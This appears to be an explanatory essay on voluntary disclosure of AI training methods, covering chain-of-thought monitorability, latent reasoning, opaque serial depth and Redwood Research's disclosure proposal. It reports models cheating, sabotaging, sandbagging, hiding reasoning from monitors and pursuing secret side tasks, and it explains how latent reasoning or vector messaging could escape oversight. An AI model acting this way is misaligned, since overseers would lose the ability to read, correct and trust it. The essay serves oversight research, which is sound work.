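# Voluntary disclosure of new AI training methods to safety researchers

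## Why safety researchers need to know how a model was trained

Method-level disclosure means sharing information about how a company trained or built an AI model, rather than giving access to the model or sharing the results of tests on it. It matters to safety researchers because much of what they know about language models holds only for models made in a particular way. The leading companies used to publish much of their research, but *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) observed that they rarely did so by 2024. An outside researcher can therefore spend a year learning to detect a model's misbehavior and never hear that the next model was made with a method to which that work does not apply. Several voluntary norms would have companies tell at least some outsiders about such changes, through publication, confidential notice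 to a government body or disclosure under contract.

### How models come to reason in text

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a neural network's weights until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The network generates text one token at a time, adding each new token to the existing text and running again on the result.

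In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have used RL to make models write at length before they answer. This text, which the model writes for itself, is called its chain of thought. OpenAI writes in its account of GPT-5.4 Thinking that RL teaches its reasoning models to think before they answer.

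In the simplest form of this training, the score depends only on the outcome, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, and not on the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, points out that the reward therefore affects the chain of thought only indirectly. As a result, the chain of thought can contain things that training would have punished in an answer, such as a plan to cheat.

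They also explained why the chain of thought should contain anything important. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, networks in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. Information at the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. People can usually follow it because pretraining on human writing gave the model a strong habit of using words as people do. On easier tasks a model could do without the chain of thought, so what a reader learns there depends on the model's tendency to think out loud, which is less reliable than a need to do so.

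Much safety work now depends on the reasoning that models write out. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model was released. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many instances of cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and the company does this in its internal deployments.

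*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict something of interest about a model's behaviour, in this case from its chain of thought. The text has to contain the relevant information and the monitor has to understand it, but the text doesn't have to include every step. If a model multiplying long numbers skips the step "2 × 2 = 4", any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work.

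Anthropic monitors its models' reasoning text, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that such text from any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture. Anthropic defends the narrower claim that if a topic does not appear legibly in the text, the model is probably not reasoning about it in any sophisticated sequence of steps. This argument depends on the premise that any reasoning outside the text has to fit into a single pass through the network.

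### When a new method undoes old findings

For the purposes of disclosure, a paradigm-changing method is one whose adoption makes earlier safety findings or tools unreliable. A method does not qualify just because it is new or makes models more capable. A much larger pretraining run might produce a far stronger model without affecting any monitoring tool, while a small change to the reward might make one of those tools unreliable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that readable reasoning could disappear through changes to the rewards in RL or through architectures that reason without text.

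RL on long chains of thought has already forced researchers to recheck one safety result. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested models that wrote out reasoning only because a prompt asked for it. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiment, they built sets of similar questions that shared a biasing feature, and found that the feature changed the answers while the written reasoning never mentioned it. A reader in 2023 could fairly conclude that such explanations were a poor guide to what had produced the answer. But that reasoning was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. RL on outcomes removed much of that pressure and trained models to use the reasoning to reach correct answers, so the 2023 result could not show whether the new models' reasoning was faithful. Researchers had to run the experiments again to learn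 that part of the 2023 conclusion still held, because reasoning models also leave out unflattering information in many cases.

More RL could again put existing findings in doubt. Korbak and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models trained on outcome rewards drifted away from legible English. Today's monitoring depends on the finding that people and simple monitors can read the text, and that might no longer hold if models drifted in the same way.

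The other change moves computation out of text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) defines latent reasoning as reasoning that occurs in opaque continuous vectors, which are lists of numbers inside a network, instead of in natural-language tokens. One method, called recurrent depth or looping, runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Another carries a compressed vector forward from token to token. In September 2026, a press report attributed recurrent depth to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

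Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning. This outside result may not hold for a model with a different architecture, because it depends on a standard Transformer having nowhere else to do long serial computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes this argument. In a standard Transformer, the longest computation that can run without passing through readable text grows with the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the text. In a network that passes a hidden state from one token to the next, it grows in direct proportion to the length of the text. Such a model might complete a hard task without writing down the step that an overseer most needs to see.

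It is less clear whether looping does this damage in practice. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested Ouro, a family of small open models from ByteDance that lets users change the number of loops. They included the correct answer in each question as the user's guess, told the model to conceal that it had used the guess, and scored how often a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the guess had driven the answer. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, going from the default four loops to eight cut the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. Five of the eight tasks showed no comparable decline, and looped models as a group were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

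These models are tiny by current standards, and eight loops is twice the number their developers chose, so the result should not be used to predict how a frontier system would behave. It does show that knowing a model is looped isn't enough to determine which earlier findings no longer apply to it. Researchers have to test the particular design, which they can't do unless they know it exists.

### The model, the test results and the method

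A company can share access, results, or methods with outsiders. Access lets them run the model themselves. Results are scores and findings from tests that the company or others have carried out. Methods cover the model's architecture, what the training rewarded, and which data went in.

Policy proposals often deliberately exclude training methods from what companies would disclose. The Foundation for American Innovation's framework would have companies announce that a model had reached a major new capability without revealing how they achieved it. Outside evaluators also tend to receive little information about training methods. METR (2026) lists what it received from OpenAI for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model and a "railfree" version of it, access to the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire. Of these, only the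 questionnaire answers could have included any information about how OpenAI trained the model.

An error at Anthropic shows why safety researchers need to know how a model was trained. While training Claude Mythos Preview, the company found that in about 8% of RL episodes a technical fault had given the code that computes the reward access to the chain of thought, so training may have rewarded reasoning for looking good. The affected episodes covered the use of graphical computer interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same fault had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

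A tester who has only the finished model and all of its reasoning text cannot tell from clean text whether the model had nothing to hide or had learned in training to leave certain things unwritten. Further tests help only partly. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that performance did not suffer. This is good evidence that the model was not using its words as a private code, but it is no evidence about topics the model had learned to avoid. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from roughly 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. An outsider with only that number would probably attribute the rise to a more capable model. Anthropic, which knew about the training fault, considers it plausible that the fault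 had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, and states that it does not know how large the effect was.

OpenAI later reported a similar accident, in which the models that grade attempts during RL had seen some of the reasoning. It published evidence that its monitorability score had stayed fairly steady over the affected training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious harm was unlikely. The evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's concern about the accident. To see why some concern remained, suppose that the model's reasoning had mentioned a power-seeking goal in one affected attempt in a thousand, and that the grader had marked down only those attempts. The model would learn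 to stop mentioning the goal, and a broad monitorability score would hardly move. The seriousness of that possibility depends on how much RL the company ran, because weak pressure can still have an effect over an enormous amount of training. OpenAI's post omitted that figure as commercially sensitive, and the reviewer called it the most important fact missing from the post.

Testers can ask developers how a model was trained. Before it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR obtained OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. METR assumed this was true and said it had not verified it. An assurance like this is the most minimal form of method-level disclosure, a single sentence about training, but the interpretation of every transcript depends on it.

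### Comparing the proposals

Proposals for sharing methods differ in what the company discloses, to whom, when, who checks it, and what happens if the company declines. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), for example, would have companies disclose enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge whether a model could do much more complex reasoning without writing it down. It also covers capable models that the company never releases. The public would get the main findings, and third-party experts would see unredacted results of monitorability experiments. Companies would report regularly, perhaps every six months, with a possible extra review when a new method greatly increases the capacity for hidden reasoning.

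If a developer discloses a model's training method a year after release, researchers can correct the record, but it is too late to affect how anyone tested or used the model during that year.

Redwood suggests that outsiders could check a company's account of its training without seeing the architecture. Interviews with staff might be enough, if employees could also report a false account to the evaluator. This would help expose a company that misleads evaluators, but a company that is itself mistaken is harder to catch. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the fault behind the 8% figure went unnoticed for a long time, and that a separate error of the same sort had already affected Opus 4.6. If evaluators had interviewed Anthropic's staff during those months, the staff could have answered in good faith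 and been wrong. A useful check would examine training records as well as what people believe about them.

Redwood's proposal includes no penalty for companies that decline, which is typical of voluntary norms. No law obliges a company to follow such a norm, so one that refuses risks losing at most some reputation, some business or the goodwill of its peers. A contract with an evaluator can bind a company that signs it, but the company is free not to sign. Voluntary norms also tend to be worded in ways that give companies discretion. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry's own safety body, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work, "all else equal", and that they report monitorability results in model cards "as appropriate". It adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Some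 laws now require related safety reporting, but the company that invents a new training method still largely decides whether to describe it to outside researchers.

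## What a useful disclosure would say about a method

A full account of a new architecture would help safety researchers most, but it would also give competitors the design. In its proposal of 10 September 2026, Redwood Research tried to pick out facts that would help researchers while leaving most of the design secret. Under the proposal, companies would report, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow models to reason or communicate in internal numerical states that people can't read. They would regularly share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method, and have third parties review it. They would also publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning.

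### Scope and timing

The proposal covers near-frontier models, meaning all of a company's general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It excludes specialized image generators. It includes prototypes that only the company's own researchers use, because outsiders' understanding of monitorability has to keep up with research on new architectures, and because abandoning a hard-to-monitor architecture is easier early in development than late.

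The threshold rises as public models improve. In October, the proposal would cover a prototype that matched the best public model of the previous April. A small experiment with a new architecture would fall below the threshold, so companies could try out ideas freely and would be expected to describe one only after scaling it up.

Redwood suggests an extra review, in addition to six-monthly ones, for methods that allow much more hidden reasoning. Without it, a company that changed its architecture the week after a review could use the new model internally for almost six months before anyone outside heard of it.

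### Counting steps between readable points

Companies and researchers could argue for a long time about how much architectural detail is enough. Redwood therefore suggests opaque serial depth as a minimally invasive default. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this measure in March 2026. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps a system can take without passing through something readable.

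Counting layers would be simpler but ambiguous, because a normalization step, which rescales the numbers between two operations, could count as its own layer or as part of the one before it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by using circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. They treat the network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes at most two numbers, and count the gates along the longest path from input to output. Operations that run in parallel do not lengthen the path, so a thousand parallel multiplications count as one step. Adding up the thousand results takes ten steps, because each round of adding pairs only halves the number of sums left.

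The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and applies a simple function to the result (one step). In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by their weights (one step), adds the products (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output neuron multiplies four numbers by their weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps). The network's depth is the total number of steps, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

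The formal definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. Finding that circuit is probably infeasible for a real model, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits by hand for four models in Google's open Gemma 3 family, ranging from 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B to 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. They also published a program that calculates a limit from a model's code in a few seconds. Its limits are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some shortcuts. The program needs only the architecture, so a company can run it before training begins.

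To calculate *opaque* depth, the analyst marks certain points in the circuit as readable and counts only the stretches between them. In a standard Transformer, every token the model writes is a readable point, so the longest opaque stretch is a single forward pass (one run through the layers to produce the next token), however much the model writes.

Theory gives some reason to care about this number. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits of any reasonable size can't solve certain problems, including a standard form of planning. A network with limited depth should therefore have trouble doing much planning within one forward pass. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't establish a particular depth at which a real model could plan sabotage without writing out its reasoning. Neither Google DeepMind nor Redwood has proposed such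 a threshold.

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points the analyst marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point. The other is to ask what training optimized that information for, because a model trained to imitate human writing will probably use words as people do. They acknowledge that both require a good deal of judgment.

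Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at Redwood to accompany the disclosure proposal, turn the question about training into rules. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, because it counts steps between points rooted in natural language. To qualify as readable, a point has to meet three conditions:

- Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose, and so does text from another model that itself meets the rules.
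- The model may use only tokens that got their meaning in pretraining, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as the one that ends a text.
- The developer must not have altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

These rules also mean that, during training, a developer may not send gradients (the signals used to adjust a network's weights) back through the tokens as if the tokens were ordinary internal numbers.

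The condition on tokens excludes COCONUT, a method from Meta in which the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a word. It also excludes abstract chain of thought, in which the developer adds new tokens with no intended relation to human language. The condition on altering the model closes a loophole. A developer could take a model that reasons in vectors, train a converter to write each vector as a block of text, and have the model turn the text back into a vector at the next step. Every intermediate state would look like language, but the words would only encode the vectors.

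Redwood and Google DeepMind sometimes disagree about what counts as readable. In some recent methods, the model passes on a weighted blend of several likely next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind would still count the blend as readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the method doesn't change training. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood would not, because pretraining didn't include such blends. If a model takes 1,000 of these steps before it answers, its depth is a thousand times greater by Redwood's rules than by Google DeepMind's reasoning.

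Google DeepMind ran into the same problem with DiffusionGemma, a model it had released. The model drafts a block of text all at once, then revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing the draft tokens and a set of vectors from each revision to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives its depth as 608,016 if the states between revisions are opaque and 23,571 if they are readable. Those figures are 28.6 and 1.1 times the depth of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure is roughly three times too high for normal use. In support of the lower figure, the paper shows that cutting each vector down to its eight most probable tokens did not hurt the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests.

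This is good evidence that the model needs little from the vectors beyond a handful of tokens. It is weaker evidence that people can follow those tokens, since many of the eight were hard to interpret. A stricter cut that kept only tokens with a probability above 3% also preserved performance, and the tokens left were mostly guesses at the final text or at nearby words. Under Redwood's rules, DiffusionGemma still falls in the high-depth group. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that techniques for reading a network's internals can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect those techniques to work less well on larger models.

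A useful disclosure would include both figures and the assumption behind each, as Google DeepMind's did, because either figure alone would give readers a badly incomplete picture. Redwood would also like companies to report when they train a model on the outputs of a high-depth model. The new model could have a low depth and still pick up skills it could not have learned under observation, such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

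### A worked example

For a standard Transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because the circuit has to add the terms of each layer's long sums in pairs. The formula assumes that every token can use all the earlier ones. Many leading models restrict this to save computation, which makes them somewhat shallower on long texts.

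A hypothetical model has 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2^13) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2^17). Each layer therefore contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

| Version of the invented model | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| All layers run twice per token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 1,000 latent steps before answering | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

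According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-source model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The ordinary and twice-looped versions are both well below 17,000. The version with 1,000 latent steps has a depth about 300 times that figure, and just four latent steps would exceed it, with a depth of 20,640.

Ordinary growth raises the number slowly. Doubling the context of the invented model adds one step in each of its 60 layers, which increases the total by about 1%. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. From this and the historical growth in training compute, Redwood Research estimates that depth would grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A company could double depth immediately by looping its model twice.

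A company can also use loops without adding any depth. If it replaces 120 separate layers with 60 that run twice, the depth stays about the same. Researchers who know only that a model uses loops therefore know little about how much reasoning it can do without writing it out. The depth also depends on how the loop handles stored results. A Transformer stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, and each layer normally reads only the results stored at its own depth. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Sheffield and colleagues warn about a looped design in which layers at different depths share this cache. Results from late in one token's computation can then feed into an early stage of the next token's, so the depth grows with every token the model writes. A company that reported only the number of loops would omit whether layers share the cache this way, which matters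 more.

Depth figures from different methods are not comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research counts 1,954 steps, close to the approximate formula's 1,976. Google DeepMind counts 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with its program. Redwood's figure is lower because Redwood lets each gate perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, which merges several small steps into one. For the same reason, Google DeepMind's figure of 21,235 for one of its Gemma 4 models does not contradict Redwood's ceiling of 17,000.

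Redwood proposes that each company publish its method for calculating depth, apply it to some open-weight models, and report its own model's depth as a multiple of one of those models' depths. If an open model came to 3,440 by the same method, the company with the invented model would report 1.5. Sheffield and colleagues quote a similar comparison from OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of GPT-6 Astra within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders cannot turn his statement into a number.

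Describing a model's depth only as a multiple of an open model's depth protects the design well, since 60 layers run once and 30 layers run twice give the same multiple. But it also hides whether the model uses loops, which researchers may need to know. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang could study how loops affected Ouro's monitorability because they knew that the model had them. A researcher who learns only that a model is 1.5 times as deep as an open one cannot tell whether the Ouro findings are relevant to it.

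### What depth leaves out

NLS depth depends on a system's design and hardly at all on what the system learns from its rewards. If RL gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the depth stays the same, because the model began with human language and still uses the same tokens. Sheffield and colleagues accept this deliberately, so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains the model. Redwood Research considered also requiring that the text stay legible, but tentatively decided against it. Companies would then have a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which might make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

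The choice is reasonable, but a report on depth would have missed the accident at Anthropic, where the code that computed rewards had access to the model's reasoning. The fault did not change the architecture, so it would not have triggered an extra review based on depth either. Developers can also train a model to work out several steps of its reasoning in one forward pass, which removes those steps from the text without changing the depth. Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra linked their declining transparency to training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to architecture and growing capability. A company would therefore have to describe its rewards as well as the model's depth, although depth is easier to quantify.

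Some designs get a low depth even though their reasoning may be hard to follow. A text diffusion model that passes only tokens between revisions meets all of Redwood's rules. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one draft might read "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7". A reader could see that the answer had changed without being able to tell why.

Depth is also a poor guide to latent communication between agents. Suppose a company has a model that already does long stretches of reasoning in vectors, and many copies of it work together and exchange messages in English. If the company lets the copies exchange vectors instead, the longest opaque path may not grow much, but an overseer can no longer read the messages between them. For this case, Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation in any group of models that exchange information without readable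 text. It warns that switching from English to vectors could be easy once a company has a model that already reasons in vectors. The disclosure proposal therefore covers depth and also whether agents communicate in latents, whether they store shared memories that way, and whether they receive parts of each other's KV cache.

The measure can also err in the other direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has an unusually high NLS depth for its type. Most of it comes from a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. The model runs this procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, at about 100 steps each time, which adds about 12,200 steps. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it couldn't hold a hidden plan. Redwood calls the result a flaw in its definition. A company in this position could explain the excess by disclosing how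 much computation the procedure uses and how many learned parameters it has, without describing the rest of the design.

Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, is harder to judge because its extra depth comes from a different form of attention that does use learned parameters. Redwood considers it somewhat more concerning than a normal Transformer of its size, but probably less so than one that reached the same depth with more layers. Small differences in depth between unlike architectures therefore don't mean much. A 300-fold difference would matter, but neither of these models comes close to that.

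### Ability without a chain of thought

Redwood suggests that a company could test how much silent reasoning its model can do, either in addition to or instead of calculating how much the architecture permits. The company would give the model tasks, make it answer without writing any reasoning first, and compare its score with its score under normal conditions.

A more capable model will usually score higher both overall and without a chain of thought, so a rise in the second score proves little by itself. To check whether a new method raises that score disproportionately, Redwood suggests expressing both scores on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and comparing the change with the historical trend. For illustration, suppose past models gained one point without a chain of thought for every two they gained overall. A new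 method that added six points overall and three without a chain of thought would fit the trend, while one that added six to both would specifically improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Third parties would verify the results, and the tests would cover a reasonable share of near-frontier models.

This measure is closer to what safety researchers care about, and it applies to changes in training as well as architecture. A model that had learned to do several steps in one forward pass would have a higher silent score but the same depth. Such a comparison would be informative for OpenAI's Astra, for example, because *astra is hard to monitor* describes it as much better than its predecessor at doing things without any chain of thought.

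It is hard to get models to show what they can do. A model that answers badly without a chain of thought may lack the ability, may not be using it fully, or may be underperforming on purpose. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks helps to rule out the last two explanations, and Redwood Research proposes a significant amount of it. But Redwood concedes that heavy fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities, so that the test overstates what the original could do. With a very different architecture, it might not be clear what would count as fair preparation. A company also can't run the test until it has trained the model, after it has spent most of the money. Redwood prefers depth as the basic measure largely for these last reasons, but the two measures work well together. A company can consider depth when deciding whether to train a model, then use the silent score to check whether the extra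 depth made a difference.

### Verifying a secret architecture

Redwood's plan is to rely on staff interviews and a whistleblowing route, without showing outsiders the architecture. This is more plausible for depth than for many other facts about training, because the calculation for a standard model needs only a few numbers, which the engineers who built the model know. Staff can easily overlook a fault in the code that computes rewards, but they are unlikely to be wrong about how many layers their model has or whether it writes a token between passes.

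The interviewer also has to be free to publish the answer. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of an assessment that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Under similar terms, a company could block publication of a depth figure obtained only through interviews, although the public could learn that it had refused to confirm one.

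Employees must also believe that they can talk safely. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Other employees can't easily tell which account is right, and some may keep quiet. A protected reporting route would have to define in advance what staff may tell the verifier, so that they don't have to guess what is allowed.

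### Evidence and a written policy

A depth figure shows what a model could do without writing out its reasoning, but companies would also have to show what their models actually do. Redwood wants them to publish their views on how monitorable their near-frontier models are, along with their evidence. Ideally, that evidence would include stress tests that try to get a model to reason or misbehave without revealing it in its chain of thought. Outside experts would check the company's description against the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary.

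OpenAI has already done something like this on a small scale. Before it published its account of accidentally grading chains of thought, it shared a draft with Redwood Research, discussed the problems in detail and changed the text to address the most important criticisms. Redwood's proposal would go further by letting reviewers run their own tests.

A method's architecture matters even when its test results are good. A reply in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is another word for latent reasoning) argues that anyone who relies on monitorability tests alone will overestimate safety, and recommends commitments that cover architecture as well. Redwood Research gives a good reason for this. A model that can reason in vectors may still write out its plans from habit, and so pass the tests. But because it no longer needs to write them out, further training could remove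 the habit much more easily than in a model that has to write out its plans to do the work.

Redwood wants each company to publish a policy on architectures that the company believes could greatly increase latent reasoning. In it, the company would list these architectures and explain how it would recognize one. It would also describe what test results would persuade it that such an architecture had not reduced monitorability, and how it intends to trade performance against monitorability. Redwood would like companies to reveal roughly what share of their research computing and how many researchers they devote to these architectures, so that outsiders can debate the policy before a model is finished.

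The Frontier Model Forum's advice to prefer architectures that need written reasoning applies only when all else is equal, so a company can follow it and still adopt a latent-reasoning architecture that performs slightly better. A policy along Redwood's lines would have to be more specific. For example, a company might promise not to use any model with more than three times the depth of a named open model until outside experts had reviewed its stress tests. Anyone could then check the company's next depth report against that promise.

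## Statements on training methods in system cards and safety frameworks

Opaque serial depth doesn't cover rewards, so a company that reported it would still need to describe how it trained the model, most naturally in a document it already publishes. Large developers issue a system card with each major model, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published frontier safety frameworks. These documents cover testing at length but contain very little about training.

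The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs. In the first, OpenAI lists broad sources of data, such as "information that is publicly available on the internet", and mentions filters for personal information and harmful material. In the second, it explains that its models learn to reason through RL and that "they can produce a long internal chain of thought" before they reply, the same words it had used in its card for o3 and o4-mini. The third is only a note about comparing scores with those of earlier models. OpenAI doesn't disclose in the section what the training rewarded, whether any grader read the reasoning, how much RL it ran or what architecture the model has.

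GPT-5.4 Thinking was also one of the models whose reasoning OpenAI had accidentally exposed to graders. According to Redwood Research, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts. OpenAI found the fault only after it built a system to detect such training and searched its past runs. A full account of the company's rewards published before that search would probably have been wrong on this point.

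### What researchers have asked companies to report

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, and weigh the results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They suggested having another model rate how readable the reasoning is, testing how well the model reasons without writing anything down, and altering the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes. They also suggested measuring directly how often a monitor catches misbehavior.

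They gave examples of how the results might affect decisions. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. If supervising the reasoning made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, the developer might accept the loss. A developer that chose an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might record the decision in the system card. Outsiders would learn about a method only in the last example, and only if the developer deployed the model.

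The authors wrote as individuals, so their involvement does not mean their employers adopted the requests. They were also wary of firm promises not to supervise the chain of thought, because some ways of doing so might make models safer. But a company can disclose whether it trains on the chain of thought without promising never to do so.

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked every AI company to state whether and how it trains against the chain of thought, meaning that it penalizes a model for what its reasoning contains. At that point OpenAI said that it did not, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had said nothing. Greenblatt found Anthropic's silence especially striking because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise thorough and had a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful. He took the omission as some evidence that the company did train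 against the reasoning and preferred not to say so. He accepted that some forms of this training might be harmless, or worth their drawbacks, but wanted companies to give enough detail for others to judge. He suggested that a company worried about revealing trade secrets could tell a third party without a conflict of interest, such as METR, which would then publish its conclusions.

Anthropic clarified its position on Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in the Haiku 4.5 system card. The next card, for Opus 4.5, apparently did not repeat the statement, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its practice or just left out a sentence. A company can avoid this problem by answering the same question in every card, even when the answer has not changed.

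OpenAI told METR that there had been no "direct" training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning, but training can also affect reasoning in many indirect ways, several of which Korbak and colleagues list. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning as well. If the people who rate answers also see the reasoning, their preferences about it can affect the reward. Developers may also use a monitor to find tasks on which the model cheats, fix those tasks and train again. Over many runs, this could favour models whose cheating doesn't show in their reasoning. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on flaws in the earlier models' reasoning. A company could do all of this and still truthfully deny applying direct pressure, so a statement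 would be more informative if it covered each of these routes.

In a January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It declined to recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, because public readers might pressure companies to clean it up. The Forum did not ask companies in the brief to report whether they follow the training recommendation, so a company could depart from it without anyone outside finding out.

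### Four indicators of monitorability

Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest made the general request for evaluations more specific in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a workshop paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They asked companies to give qualified outsiders access to the chain of thought and to report four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. Davies and Bearman (2026) revised the paper in November, after OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessors.

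Naturalness is how easily a person can follow the text. The July version would have measured the share of reasoning tokens that counted as human language. The revision uses a rating from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which a language model assigns after its developers calibrate it against human ratings. The change makes sense because a passage can consist entirely of English words and still be very hard to follow. When OpenAI described a case of misbehaving agents in October 2026, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning.

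Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can fail, and they want companies to test for each:

- A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Tests with a biasing cue, like those of Turpin and colleagues in 2023, can detect this.
- The model may need to write tokens in order to do more computation, while the words themselves don't describe that computation. A tester alters or removes parts of the reasoning and checks whether performance falls. A fall is reassuring, because it suggests that the model was using what it wrote.
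- A model may hide information in its choice or order of words. A paraphrasing test, like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, can detect this, and here a fall in performance is a bad sign.

Companies would run the tests before and after post-training (the training that follows pretraining, including RL). Outsiders could then see whether post-training had made the reasoning less faithful, without learning how the company did it.

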